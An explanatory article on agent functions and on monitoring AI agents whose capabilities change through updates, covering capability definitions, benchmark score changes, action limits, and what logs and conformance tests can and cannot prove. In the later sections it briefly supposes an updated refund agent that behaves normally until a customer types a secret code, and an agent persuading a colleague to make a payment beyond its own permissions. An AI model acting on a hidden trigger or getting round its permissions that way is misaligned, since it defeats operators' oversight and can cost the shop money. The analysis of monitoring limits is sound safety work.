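# Agent functions and the monitoring of AI agents whose capabilities change through algorithm updates

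## Agent functions, actions and capabilities

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them. Examples include a robot vacuum cleaner, a program that plays a video game, and a language model that edits files on a computer. The agent function is the abstract rule that specifies the agent's next action for every possible history of what it has perceived. This rule is distinct from the code that carries it out and from the machine that runs the code. Most claims about the effects of an update depend on distinguishing between the three.

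Suppose a shop uses an agent to handle refunds, and the developer installs a new version. The list of permitted actions stays the same: the agent may look up an order, write to the customer and refund money up to a fixed limit. Someone at the shop must now determine whether the new version can do things the old one could not, or fails at things the old one managed. The unchanged list gives little evidence about either.

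In 2022, research still offered limited help with monitoring agents whose capabilities change. Nayyar, Verma and Srivastava (2022) observed in *Differential Assessment of Black-Box AI Agents* that most earlier work on predicting the behaviour of black-box agents (agents whose internals the assessor cannot read) assumed their capabilities were static. Some of the remaining work learned a description of the agent from scratch.

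### The agent function

The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), set out precise definitions as groundwork for a theory of how well a machine with limited computing time can act. They start from a set $O$ of percepts, where a percept is whatever the agent takes in at one instant, and a set $A$ of actions that the agent can carry out in the outside world. Time runs in steps numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. The percept history at step $t$ is the sequence of all percepts from step 0 to step $t$, and $O^t$ stands for the set of all such histories, of whatever length. The agent function is then a mapping

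$$f: O^t \to A$$

and the action at step $t$ is the value of $f$ for the history up to that step. It may be a null action, for example while the agent is still computing. Nothing in the definition refers to reasoning, goals or beliefs, so it covers systems that have them and systems that do not.

*Intelligent Agents*, the second chapter of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* by Russell and Peter Norvig, illustrates the idea with a vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares, A and B. The agent perceives which square it is on and whether that square is dirty. It can move left, move right, suck up the dirt or do nothing. One simple function for this world is to suck if the current square is dirty and otherwise to move to the other square. As a table, it begins like this:

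| Percept history | Action |
|---|---|
| [A, Clean] | Right |
| [A, Dirty] | Suck |
| [B, Clean] | Left |
| [B, Dirty] | Suck |
| [A, Clean], [A, Clean] | Right |
| [A, Clean], [A, Dirty] | Suck |
| … | … |

The last two rows never apply in the ordinary two-square world, because an agent that perceives a clean square A moves right and should next perceive square B. They still belong to the function, since $f$ covers every possible history, including those that the agent's own behaviour has so far prevented. If a wheel slips and the agent stays in A, the fifth row determines its next action.

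The table also grows very fast. With four possible percepts, there are 4 histories of length one, 16 of length two and 64 of length three, and a table for the first ten steps has about 1.4 million rows. *Intelligent Agents* estimates that a table for chess would have 10^150 rows or more, while the observable universe has fewer than 10^80 atoms. An assessor could in principle reconstruct an agent's function by trying every history and noting the response, but this is infeasible for any agent of practical interest.

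Determining the outcomes of an agent's actions requires an environment, $E$. It consists of a set of states with a starting state, a transition function that yields the next state from the current state and the agent's action, and a perceptual filter that yields the percept from the current state and may hide much of that state. At each step, the state produces a percept, the percept extends the history, $f$ maps the history to an action, and the action produces the next state. Together, $f$ and $E$ determine the entire sequence of states, which Russell and Subramanian write as $\mathit{effects}(f, E)$. They assume a deterministic setting with discrete steps, but note that the definitions extend to other settings with more complicated notation.

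### Programs, machines and value

A function needs something to carry it out. Russell and Subramanian split the physical agent into a program, $l$, and an architecture, $M$, which is the machine that runs the program and connects it to the environment. The program has an internal state, where it keeps whatever it remembers. In each time step the architecture takes the program, its internal state and the new percept, executes a finite number of instructions, and returns a new internal state and an action:

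$$M: L_M \times I \times O \to I \times A$$

Here $L_M$ is the set of programs that the machine $M$ can run, and $I$ is the set of internal states. A program $l$ running on $M$ implements an agent function, written $\mathit{Agent}(l, M)$, which maps each possible percept history to the action that $l$ outputs after it. The function depends on both the program and the machine, because the same program may finish a calculation a step earlier on a faster machine and so act differently.

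Most functions have no such implementation. The set of those that do is

$$\mathit{Feasible}(M) = \{ f \mid \text{there is an } l \in L_M \text{ with } f = \mathit{Agent}(l, M) \}$$

Feasibility is stricter than computability because it requires a program that produces the right output at the right step, not just eventually. The 1995 paper uses chess under tournament rules as an example. A program that searches the tree of moves to the end would choose the best move in every position but lose on time, so the function that always maximises expected points lies outside $\mathit{Feasible}(M)$ for an ordinary personal computer. An update to the program either replaces the agent function with another in $\mathit{Feasible}(M)$ or leaves it unchanged.

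The second case is easy to produce. *Intelligent Agents* gives two programs for the vacuum cleaner. One stores the complete percept history and looks up the action in the full table. The other uses only the current percept and follows three rules: suck if the square is dirty, otherwise go right from A and left from B. Both return the same action for any percept history, so they implement the same function, provided that both answer within the time step. A developer who replaced the table with the three rules would rewrite the whole program without changing the agent's behaviour.

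Whether such a rewrite matters to anyone depends on outcomes. Let $U$ be a utility function that assigns a number to each sequence of states. It belongs to whoever judges the agent and lies outside both the agent and its environment. The value of an agent function in an environment is the utility of the states that it brings about, and the value of a program on a machine is the value of the function they implement:

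$$V(f, E) = U(\mathit{effects}(f, E))$$
$$V(l, M, E) = V(\mathit{Agent}(l, M), E)$$

If the judge is unsure which environment the agent will face, a probability-weighted average over environments takes the place of the single value.

In the second equation $l$ and $M$ appear on the right-hand side only inside $\mathit{Agent}(l, M)$. Two programs that implement the same function therefore score the same in every environment and by every standard, however different their code. If two versions score differently in the same deterministic environment, their functions must differ. The person at the shop can't tell from the size of a code change described in the release notes whether the agent can do anything new, because a complete rewrite may leave the function unchanged and a one-line fix may change it.

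### Actions and capabilities

*Discovering User-Interpretable Capabilities of Black-Box Planning Agents* (Verma, Marpally and Srivastava, 2022) distinguishes an agent's actions from its capabilities. Actions are the elementary choices the agent would have even if it had learned nothing, while capabilities are the high-level behaviours it achieves through planning and learning. Citing a 1997 article by Russell, the paper adds that capabilities result from the agent function, so an update to the algorithm can change them without changing the actions available to the agent. In a game modelled on *The Legend of Zelda*, for instance, the actions are keystrokes, and the capabilities include picking up the key and defeating the monster Ganon. One algorithm may achieve these with the same keystrokes that another algorithm fails to use successfully.

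Verma and colleagues make the remark about updates in part of one sentence, in a paper on an algorithm that discovers an agent's capabilities by testing it. They offer no experiment on updated agents, but none is needed because the claim follows from the definitions. They describe a capability by the conditions under which it applies and the effects it has. For example, if the player stands next to a living monster, then the player can act so as to reach a state in which the monster is dead. Let $U$ be 1 for every sequence of states that reaches the outcome and 0 for every other sequence. The agent has the capability exactly if $V(f, E) = 1$ whenever the starting state of $E$ meets the conditions. A capability is thus a special case of value, and depends on the program only through the function $f$. If $f$ changes, the value may change, even if $f$ still picks from the same set $A$.

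The agents in that paper are simple. They see the complete state of the game, nothing happens by chance, and for a given goal their policy chooses an action based only on the current state. More general agents need the full history of percepts. An agent that takes orders also receives its goal as a percept, in the form of an instruction. Saying that such an agent can do something is therefore a claim about how $f$ responds to some instruction, possibly one that nobody has given yet.

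Evaluations of language models often leave this step out. The position paper *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025) argues that these evaluations treat scores as measurements of capability without specifying what "capability" means for the benchmark in question. Under the definition above, an assessor must at least name the starting conditions and the outcome before comparing two versions.

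### What "the same actions" can mean

A developer who says that an updated agent's actions have stayed the same may mean the actions available to the agent, the actions it has been observed taking, or its whole agent function.

Two versions of an agent can have the same set $A$ of available actions and still differ in capability in nearly any way. The vacuum world has four percepts and four actions, so there are 4^4 = 256 functions that depend only on the current percept. All of them have the same available actions, but exactly one can get both squares clean from every starting state. The other 255, including the function that does nothing, each fail from some starting state. The successful function has to suck on a dirty A and on a dirty B, because otherwise one of the squares stays dirty forever. It also has to go right from a clean A and left from a clean B, because otherwise it never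 reaches the dirt on the other side.

If no sequence of actions in $A$ leads to an outcome, no agent function can bring it about. Removing an action from $A$ can therefore rule out an outcome for every future version of the agent. A list of permitted actions is useful for this purpose, but only to the extent that its entries are narrow. "Pay back up to 50 euros" restricts the refund agent considerably, while "Run a command on the server" covers almost anything a computer can do.

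A claim that an agent's observed actions are unchanged means that, in the logs, the new version did what the old one did. Formally, $f_{\text{old}}(h) = f_{\text{new}}(h)$ for every history $h$ in the record, which contains only a tiny part of the agent function's table. Suppose that the old vacuum cleaner sucks when B is dirty, the new one moves left instead, and all their other responses are the same. As long as B stays clean, their logs are identical, even though the new one can no longer clean B. If the two versions are swapped, the update adds a capability that the logs do not show. Rougher comparisons, such as a finding that both versions call the same tools about equally often, rule out even fewer differences.

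Capabilities are guaranteed to stay the same only if the whole agent function stays the same. If two functions agree on every possible percept history, then two agents that start in the same environment receive the same first percept and take the same first action. That action leads to the same second state and second percept, and the argument repeats for every later step. The state sequences are therefore identical, and so are all values and capabilities. This holds for a fixed $E$, because value also depends on the environment. A refund agent whose function has not changed can begin to fail when the bank alters its payment system.

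However, an assessor does not strictly need the whole function to stay the same, because different functions can share a capability. Once both squares are clean, the simple vacuum cleaner keeps moving between them, whereas a version with memory could stop. Both can clean the two squares, so a judge who looks only at the dirt will not tell them apart. If the machine loses a point for each movement, as in one of the variations in *Intelligent Agents*, the one that keeps moving does badly. A difference between two functions is a good reason to look for a change in capability, but there may not be one that anyone cares about.

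### A language-model agent as a function

The same mapping describes an agent built on a language model, although it is harder to write down. The agent's core is a trained model that uses its weights (numbers set in training) to turn text into probabilities for the next token, a word or part of a word. By itself, the model only produces text. According to *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026), it needs at least memory and tools to become an agent, and the simplest arrangement is a loop that receives a prompt, calls the model, executes an action, observes the result and repeats.

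This surrounding software is usually called the harness, though the term is unsettled. Some authors distinguish a scaffold, which developers assemble before a run, from the harness that executes it. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* drops the distinction because the software keeps rebuilding the scaffold while the agent runs. In classic machine learning, a harness was a suite of tests, as *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) points out. The same paper illustrates the newer usage with the documentation of Claude Code, a coding agent, which describes Claude Code as the harness and Claude as the model inside it.

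One turn of the loop matches the formula for $M$ quite closely. It starts with an internal state and a percept and ends with a new internal state and an action. When a percept arrives, such as a customer's message or the contents of a file, the harness combines it with its stored state and assembles a context. The context contains the system prompt (standing instructions), the tool descriptions, and as much of the history as will fit. The model computes probabilities for the next token, a sampling procedure draws one, and this repeats until the output is complete or reaches a limit. The harness then reads the output and, if the permissions allow, executes the tool call it contains.

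Anyone who wants to know whether two versions are the same agent has to specify everything that enters into this turn, not just the weights. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) argues that nobody can attribute a benchmark score to the weights when a redesigned interface changes what the same class of model can accomplish. According to the paper, the harness defines at least the system prompt, the available actions, the encoding of observations, the policy for the context window (the limited amount of text the model can take in at once) and the stopping rule. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) adds the location of the agent's stored state, failure handling and budget control.

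The boundaries between an agent's components are partly a matter of taste. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) uses the equation "Agent = Model + Harness" but counts the token limits, the temperature (a setting that controls how strongly sampling favours the likeliest tokens) and even the choice of model as parts of the harness. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) lists settings such as reasoning effort separately from the base model, the harness and the tools. These differences don't affect the agent function as long as the list of components is complete. *SIA* (2026), which treats updates to the weights separately from updates to the harness, also includes the grader, the program that computes the reward for each answer. The grader does not belong on the list, because in Russell and Subramanian's terms it stands for the utility function and lies outside the agent. An assessor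 who included it could mistake a change in the grading for a change in the agent.

The system prompt needs more care, because one can place it inside the program or among the percepts. The model receives it as text, just as it receives the user's instructions, so the natural choice is to make it the first entry in every percept history. Call the prompt $p$ and the resulting function $g$. If the operator fixes $p$ and the users cannot alter it, the agent they actually deal with is the narrower function

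$$f_p(h) = g(p, h)$$

A new system prompt changes $f_p$ but leaves $g$ the same. The shop is then running a different agent, even though the model's provider has changed nothing. The relevant function for monitoring the deployed agent is $f_p$, so a new prompt counts as an update.

Memory raises a similar problem. The model's parameters do not change during use, as *Inference after coding agents* notes, so the model retains nothing from one conversation to the next. Anything the agent carries over is stored in the harness or in files. If the assessor counts these stores as internal state, the percept history goes back to when the agent started work, and an agent that behaves differently on Friday than on Monday may have the same function but a longer history. If the assessor empties the stores before every test, each history starts again, and the results describe only how the agent behaves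 without memory of earlier work.

When an agent uses tools, its list of actions $A$ depends on where the agent's boundary is drawn. If the harness passes a request to an outside service, the request is an action and the reply is the next percept. If the tool is a calculator inside the harness, its use can count as part of the agent's own computation, so that only the final message is an action. A new tool enlarges $A$ under the first description, but under the second it changes the program and leaves $A$ as it was. The claim that an agent's list of actions is unchanged therefore has a definite meaning only if the boundary is specified and is the same for both versions.

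The compute budget (the number of tokens, turns or seconds the agent may use) corresponds to the limit on instructions per time step in the 1995 definitions. It belongs in the specification because an agent allowed to compute for longer can respond differently to the same history.

Because the sampling procedure draws tokens at random, the same history can lead to different actions, so the function has to return a probability distribution over $A$ rather than a single action. This is usually written $\pi(a \mid h)$, the probability of action $a$ after history $h$. The history must now include the agent's own earlier actions as well as its percepts. These actions are part of the text from which the model computes its next output, and they can no longer be worked out from $f$ and the percepts, as they could for a deterministic agent. *Inference after coding agents* represents the randomness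 with a separate term, which covers both the token draws and other nondeterminism in running the model. Lowering the temperature may therefore not be enough to make an agent repeat itself exactly.

When an agent's outputs are probabilistic, values become expected values and a capability becomes a success rate. Someone then has to decide what rate, over how many attempts, counts as being able to do a task. An agent that succeeds in 5% of independent attempts will usually fail on a single try, but its chance of at least one success in twenty tries is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. Comparing versions also becomes harder. The whole function is unchanged only if both versions have the same output distribution after every history, and a single output that differs from last week's is no evidence that the function has changed. *Intelligent Agents* notes in a footnote that identifying the probabilities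 would require trying each percept sequence many times.

A usable specification of the refund agent lists the model version, system prompt text, harness version, tools and their permissions, initial memory contents, sampling settings and budget. The shop can fill in some of these entries itself, but it may know nothing about the model's weights except the name under which the provider sells the model, because the model usually runs on the provider's server while the harness runs elsewhere.

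## How an update changes capabilities while the actions stay the same

Even if the tools and permissions in this specification stay fixed, another entry can change. The agent may then compute faster, search further ahead, or choose differently because its developer retrained the model. Any of these changes can add or remove capabilities. In small examples, one can list what the old and new versions do and count how often they differ.

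### Faster execution

A faster machine runs the same program through the same steps, but the speed is more than a convenience when the environment changes while the program runs. Russell and Subramanian illustrate this with a mail sorter, which reads the address on each letter and sends the letter to a bin. Letters arrive at irregular intervals, and the sorter jams if a letter arrives before it has sorted or rejected the previous one. Its possible actions are sending a letter to one of the bins and rejecting it.

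The sorter's program is a sequence of decision procedures. Each takes some time to run and recommends an action, whose quality is its expected reward. When the deadline arrives, the agent takes the action recommended by the best procedure it has completed. If it completes the whole sequence before the deadline, it acts at once.

Their numerical example has three procedures. The first has quality 0.2 and takes 2 seconds, the second has quality 0.5 and takes 5 seconds, and the third has quality 0.7 and takes 7 seconds. The deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment between 0 and 10 seconds. Run in order, the procedures finish after 2, 7 and 14 seconds, so the third never finishes in time. The agent has no answer if the deadline falls in the first 2 seconds, an answer of quality 0.2 if it falls in the next 5, and one of quality 0.5 if it falls in the last 3. Its value is

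$$V_{\text{old}} = 0.2 \times 0 + 0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.3 \times 0.5 = 0.25$$

Now let the operator move the same program to a machine that halves every run time. The procedures finish after 1, 3.5 and 7 seconds, and the value becomes

$$V_{\text{new}} = 0.1 \times 0 + 0.25 \times 0.2 + 0.35 \times 0.5 + 0.3 \times 0.7 = 0.435$$

The program and the bins are the same as before, but the value has risen by 74%. Whether anyone would notice from watching the sorter depends on when the deadlines fall:

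| Deadline | Share of episodes | Old agent acts on | New agent acts on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 s | 10% | nothing | nothing |
| 1 to 2 s | 10% | nothing | first procedure |
| 2 to 3.5 s | 15% | first procedure | first procedure |
| 3.5 to 7 s | 35% | first procedure | second procedure |
| 7 to 10 s | 30% | second procedure | third procedure |

The two agents do the same thing when the deadline is below 1 second or between 2 and 3.5 seconds, which happens in a quarter of all episodes. They may agree more often, because two procedures can recommend the same bin. If every letter on a given day had a deadline in one of those ranges, the agents' logs would be identical.

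The change also shows up if the assessor defines a capability as something an agent either has or lacks, such as producing an answer of quality 0.5 within 4 seconds. The old agent needs 7 seconds to reach that quality and the new one needs 3.5, so the update adds the capability.

In this model a speed-up never does harm. Russell and Subramanian define a performance profile $Q(t)$, the quality of the action that the agent returns if the deadline falls at time $t$. The profile never falls as $t$ grows, because the agent keeps its best answer so far. Halving the run times gives $Q_{\text{new}}(t) = Q_{\text{old}}(2t)$, which is at least $Q_{\text{old}}(t)$ at every moment. They show that if one program's profile is at least as high as another's at every moment, its value is at least as high too, whatever the distribution of deadlines. The guarantee depends on early answers being harmless. They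 mention the opposite of a deadline, a starter's pistol, where the agent is penalized for acting before a certain time. A runner that sets off as soon as it finishes computing could do worse on a faster machine.

If the environment waits for the agent to act, the agent's speed matters only when the whole run is limited. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) reports such a limit in the preview of a puzzle-game benchmark. The organisers allowed 8 hours and at most 10 steps per second across three games, or 96,000 steps per game. An agent that needs one second to choose each step would get 9,600 steps per game, and a version that chose the same steps in half the time would get 19,200.

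### Better search or planning

Consider an agent on an open grid that can move one cell up, down, left or right. It receives a target cell, and its planner looks for a route of at most $d$ steps. If the planner finds one, the agent follows it, and otherwise the agent stays where it is. There are $4k$ cells exactly $k$ steps away, so the number of other cells that the agent can reach is

$$4(1 + 2 + \dots + d) = 2d(d+1)$$

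An agent whose planner looks 5 steps ahead can reach 60 target cells, and one whose planner looks 10 steps ahead can reach 220. Updating the planner from 5 steps to 10 therefore adds 160 reachable targets but no new moves. In Verma and colleagues' description of capabilities, the effect ("the agent is at the target") stays the same, while the condition changes from "the target is at most 5 steps away" to "the target is at most 10 steps away".

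Both planners find a shortest route to each of the 60 nearer cells, and they make the same moves if they break ties the same way. A user who sends the agent only to these cells will never see a difference.

The figures depend on what the agent does when its planner finds nothing. If it moved as close as it could to the target and then planned again, it could reach every cell of an open grid even by looking one step ahead, so deeper search would add no reachable targets. Deeper search would matter on a grid with walls, where an agent in a dead end may have to move away from its target for several steps before it can approach it. A shallow planner that always moves closer would stay stuck. An assessor who tested both versions of this replanning agent only on open grids would conclude that the update had changed nothing, which would be correct for open grids but not necessarily for grids with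 walls.

Looking further ahead takes more computation, but how much more depends on the algorithm. There are 1,365 sequences of at most five moves (counting the empty one) and about 1.4 million of at most ten. A planner that tries them all does roughly a thousand times as much work for the deeper search. Doubling the speed of the machine would not allow even one more step, because each step multiplies the work by four. However, the 1.4 million sequences end in only 221 different cells, including the start. A planner that recognises cells it has already reached has to examine fewer than four times as many cells at depth 10 as at depth 5. Replacing the first planner with the second can therefore double the depth on the same machine within the same time limit, and the update may be a few lines long.

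### A retrained policy

Many agents do little or no explicit search. A policy learned in training determines what they do in each situation, and retraining replaces that policy. The effects of retraining are harder to foresee than those of making a planner search deeper, where the developer can work out which new targets the planner will be able to reach. Retraining a neural network adjusts weights that it uses in all situations, so the developer usually has to test the network to find out what else has changed.

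The benchmark ARC-AGI-3 shows how large such differences can be when the actions stay fixed. The ARC Prize Foundation released this set of puzzle games in March 2026 and describes it in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Each game offers some or all of five keys, an undo action and the selection of one cell, so the player never has more than 4,102 elementary choices. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or what counts as winning. Nothing moves until the player acts, and the player can reason between actions without penalty.

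The April 2026 version of the foundation's paper gives Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 a score of 0.50%. On July 24, ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported a score of 30.16% for the later model Claude Opus 5. These scores measure how efficiently a model completes levels, not the share of games it wins. For each completed level, a good human player's number of actions is divided by the model's, and the ratio is capped and then squared. A model that takes 100 actions where the human takes 10 gets 1% for that level. Uncompleted levels score zero, and later levels count for more than early ones. The rise therefore reflects both completing more levels and wasting fewer actions on them.

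Both models were tested on the same kind of games and actions, but the set-ups don't match exactly. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize said its official scores come from a standardised approach without provider-specific settings. In June, however, ARC Prize reworded the system prompt, as it explained in the thread *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), and it did not re-test the six models it had already scored. It also announced a cost limit for each game. Opus 4.6 ran at "Max" reasoning effort, while ARC Prize had time to test Opus 5 only at "High".

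These differences probably account for little of the gain. ARC Prize changed the prompt because GPT and Gemini models, unlike others, replied with an action and no visible reasoning. A cost limit could only have ended Opus 5's runs early. Claude Opus 4.8, which ARC Prize tested when it introduced the new prompt, scored 1.5% on June 1. Less than two months later, Opus 5 scored twenty times as high. Scores on this benchmark depend strongly on the harness, but no known change to the official harness would produce such a jump.

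These are successive models, not one agent that was modified. Anthropic may have changed the training data, the training method or the size of the network, and two scores aren't enough to tell these causes apart. The comparison is still relevant to the shop with the refund agent. If the provider puts a new model behind the same harness, that is an update from the shop's point of view, however similar or different the two models are.

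The thread on Opus 4.8 also describes individual games, which are easier to interpret than the totals. In one game, Opus 4.8 worked out by the fifth frame that two coloured objects moved as mirror images of each other, and it cleared the first level in 24 actions. Its predecessor, Opus 4.7, took 136 actions of trial and error to clear the same level and never stated the rule. An assessor who checks only whether the model can clear that level will find no change. In another game, Opus 4.7 had not worked out which object it controlled after 295 actions. Opus 4.8 cleared three levels with the same controls, so it has a capability that Opus 4.7 did not show.

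Sources disagree about what kind of improvement lies behind such results. The Decoder reports that ARC Prize attributes Opus 5's lead to stronger logical reasoning, but this describes how the model played, not what Anthropic changed in it. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) claims in its subtitle that performance on the benchmark depends on perception, not planning. ARC Prize's own paper had concluded that perception was not the limiting factor, because Opus 4.6 went from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game when researchers gave it a hand-built harness. This result shows that the model could read the grid in that game, which is not enough to establish the general conclusion.

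A cleaner comparison comes from a single model with one setting changed. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize reports results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at six levels of reasoning effort, with the same provider-neutral harness throughout:

| Reasoning effort | Score |
|---|---|
| none | 35.2% |
| low | 17.5% |
| medium | 38.6% |
| high | 54.8% |
| xhigh | 59.3% |
| max | 62.7% |

Raising the setting from "low" to "max" more than triples the score, without retraining the model or giving it any new actions. An operator who changes this setting has therefore updated the agent, even if the model's name and list of tools stay the same.

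### Updates that remove an ability

In the same table, however, switching from no reasoning to a low level of reasoning cuts Astra's score in half. ARC Prize does not explain the drop, and a single series of runs can't show that it would recur, but it is a reason not to assume that more computation always adds capability.

An update can also raise an agent's average performance while making it worse in some cases. The mail sorter on its faster machine has a value of 0.435 when it runs the three procedures in sequence. If the developer deletes the first two and runs only the third, which now takes 3.5 seconds, the agent has an answer of quality 0.7 only when the deadline falls later than that. Its value is then 0.65 × 0.7 = 0.455. The update improves the measure that the developer is trying to maximise, and it also makes the program shorter.

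But the sorter used to have an answer after 1 second, and now it has none until 3.5 seconds. For the quarter of letters with a deadline between those times, it can no longer recommend any bin. It does better on the 35% with a deadline between 3.5 and 7 seconds and the same on the rest. A judge who cares mainly about jams could reasonably prefer the old version. The dominance result for performance profiles does not settle which version is better, because the two profiles cross. The same deletion on the slow machine would have lowered the value from 0.25 to 0.21, so a developer who tested it there would have rejected it.

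Often an update keeps an ability but changes its preconditions, as with the rover in the work of Nayyar and colleagues. A retrained refund agent might require an order number, where the old one also accepted a name and a date. It can still look up orders and refund money, and most customers notice no change, but those who have lost their order number can no longer get a refund. The developer may have intended this, to make fraud harder, without telling the shop.

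Among the Claude models, the evidence for losses on ARC-AGI-3 is thin. Opus 4.6 scored 0.50%, and *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 0.18% for the later Opus 4.7. Both scores are so close to zero that a few lucky levels could account for the gap. Opus 4.8 had the highest total so far, but ARC Prize reports that it made no progress on one game in which most models make some. A model with a higher total can still fail particular tasks that weaker models manage, so an assessor who depends on one of those tasks has to test it separately.

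### What a limit on the actions guarantees

Operators often control an agent by restricting its actions. The shop's agent may refund up to 50 euros at a time and can't do anything else to the accounts. A new version can be more dangerous than the old one even though it works under the same restriction.

However, the restriction applies only to single steps, and an agent achieves most outcomes through sequences of steps. Twenty permitted refunds of 50 euros on twenty orders add up to 1,000 euros. On the grid, a reviewer can approve each of the four moves in a minute, but there are over a million possible sequences of ten moves. A better planner or a retrained policy chooses from the same sequences as its predecessor, but may find useful or harmful ones that its predecessor never found.

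Testing the actions with a weak agent does not show what a stronger agent could do with them. The ARC Prize Foundation checked its games by having a program press keys at random. The program had to fail at every level after the introductory one in runs of up to a million steps, and the foundation accepted a level only if random play would solve it no more than once in 10,000 attempts. It then gave each game to ten people who had never seen it, and kept the game only if at least two of them solved every level. A competent player can therefore use the same keys to reach an outcome that never occurs in a million random steps. Likewise, if an old agent has worked for a year without doing any damage, that is evidence about the agent's choices, but much weaker evidence about what its permissions allow.

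One can correctly reply that this only shows the permissions to be too broad. A sufficiently narrow set of actions does limit outcomes, because every version of the agent can reach only states that some sequence of those actions leads to. Where the conditions for this hold, the guarantee is stronger than any amount of testing can give.

The main condition is that someone can establish which states are unreachable. For a small system, one can list all the reachable states. The foundation's software does this for its games by building a graph in which each state is a node and each valid action is an edge. It merges different sequences that lead to the same state, and records whether it has explored everything reachable. If it has, and the graph contains no winning state, nobody can win. If it runs out of time or memory first, it may still give a bound on how often random play succeeds, but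 that bound does not apply to a player who chooses well.

For larger systems, the practical method is to limit a total. If the payment service rejects any refund that would take the day's total above 500 euros, the agent can't pay out more than that in a day, however it plans. If the grid agent has a battery that lasts for ten moves, it can reach at most 220 other cells on one charge. That was earlier the range of one particular planner, but the battery makes it an upper limit for all planners, including one that looks a hundred steps ahead. Both limits work because they apply to the whole sequence of actions rather than to each step.

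Limits on $A$ also have to sit outside whatever the update replaces. A spending limit in the payment service stays in place when the model and the harness are replaced. An instruction in the system prompt to keep refunds below 500 euros a day does not limit $A$, because it is only one more percept, and the next version may respond to it differently.

The guarantee is weakest for actions with open-ended effects. Writing to a customer is one such action, even though it looks harmless compared with running commands on a server, because its effects depend on what the customer does. A more persuasive version of the agent could also get a colleague with wider permissions to make a payment that the agent can't make itself. To rule that out, the assessor would have to know how people would respond to every message the agent could write. The set of reachable states can also grow when neither the agent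 nor its permissions change, for example if the payment service starts issuing a voucher for each refund.

Even when a bound holds, it doesn't determine what the agent will do within it. The operator can't tell from the battery whether an update has taken the agent from 60 cells to 220 or from 220 to 60. A tighter bound would limit such changes further, but it would also rule out errands the operator wants done. With the daily limit, the shop knows the most that a faulty new version can cost it in refunds each day, but it still has to find out whether that version pays the right customers.

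## What a record of behaviour can establish

Once the new version is running, the shop logs its conversations and refunds. Each entry gives the value of the agent function for one percept history, but the log contains nothing about histories that never occurred. In a small case, one can count the possibilities that the log doesn't rule out.

### Counting the agents that fit a log

Suppose a deterministic agent runs for three steps. At each step it perceives either 0 or 1 and chooses one of three actions, *a*, *b* or *c*. There are 2 percept histories of length one, 4 of length two and 8 of length three, or 14 in all. An agent function assigns one of the three actions to each history, so there are 3^14 = 4,782,969 possible agent functions.

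Suppose the log contains one run, in which the agent perceived 0, 0, 1 and responded with *a*, *a*, *b*. This settles three rows of the function's table. Each of the other 11 rows could still hold any of the three actions, so 3^11 = 177,147 functions fit the log. The number of new rows a second run settles depends on its percepts. If they are 0, 0, 0, the run settles one new row and leaves 59,049 functions. If they start with 1, it settles three new rows and leaves 6,561. A repeat of the first run settles no new rows.

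Someone who could choose the percepts would need eight runs, one for each sequence of three percepts, to fill in the whole table. The shop can't choose what its customers write, and the number of runs needed doubles with each added step.

Now suppose the assessor knows the old version's whole table, and that in one run the new version took the same three actions as the old one would have. The new version may still have any of the 177,147 functions, only one of which is the old version's. Say some outcome occurs only if the agent chooses *c* after perceiving 1, 1, 1. A third of all possible functions give *c* for that sequence, and so do a third of the functions that fit the log. If the assessor treats every function as equally likely, the log provides no evidence about that outcome. To learn anything about an unseen row, the assessor has to assume some connection between it and the rows in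 the log.

If the agent's output is random, one observation doesn't establish even the row it belongs to. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) reports a safety failure rate of about 5.5% for a small Gemma model at temperature 0, on a fixed set of prompts. An assessor who runs each prompt once can't tell whether an average like this comes from a few prompts on which the model fails every time or many on which it fails occasionally.

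### Testing a machine from the outside

A tester who can choose the inputs can learn more than someone who only reads logs, but how much more depends on what the tester can assume about the machine. Edward Moore studied this problem in 1956 through thought experiments on sequential machines, or finite state machines. Such a machine is always in one of finitely many internal states. Each input makes it produce an output and move to its next state, so its response to a history depends only on the state that history led to.

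Vaandrager and Melse (2024), in *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines*, argue that no finite set of tests can prove two finite state machines equivalent without further assumptions. If the longest test has $N$ inputs, two machines that behave identically for the first $N$ inputs and diverge afterwards will produce the same results on every test.

Moore also introduced the combination lock machine. For example, one keypad might respond "closed" to every key, while a second does the same except when someone enters one particular sequence of six digits, to which it responds "open". A tester who resets the keypad before each attempt has a million combinations to try, and after a thousand different ones the chance of having found the right one is 0.1%. Yet the second keypad is a simple machine that needs only six internal states to track how many correct digits it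 has received so far. An updated refund agent would be a lock of this kind if it behaved exactly like its predecessor until a customer typed a certain code.

In conformance testing, the tester has a complete description of one machine, the specification, and wants to know whether a black box behaves the same way. For an update, the old version would be the specification and the new version the black box. In the 1970s Vasilevskii and Chow independently found a way to construct a finite set of tests that detects every difference, as long as the black box has no more than a stated number of states.

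Vaandrager and Melse use a turnstile as an example. It is either locked or unlocked, and its two inputs are inserting a coin and pushing the bar. If the tester assumes that the black box also has at most two states, three tests are enough:

- push twice
- insert two coins, then push
- insert one coin, then push twice

Together, these tests check the response to each input in each state and the state that follows. But a faulty turnstile that lets people through free on every third push in a row would pass all three. It needs four states to count the pushes, and the tester had assumed there were fewer.

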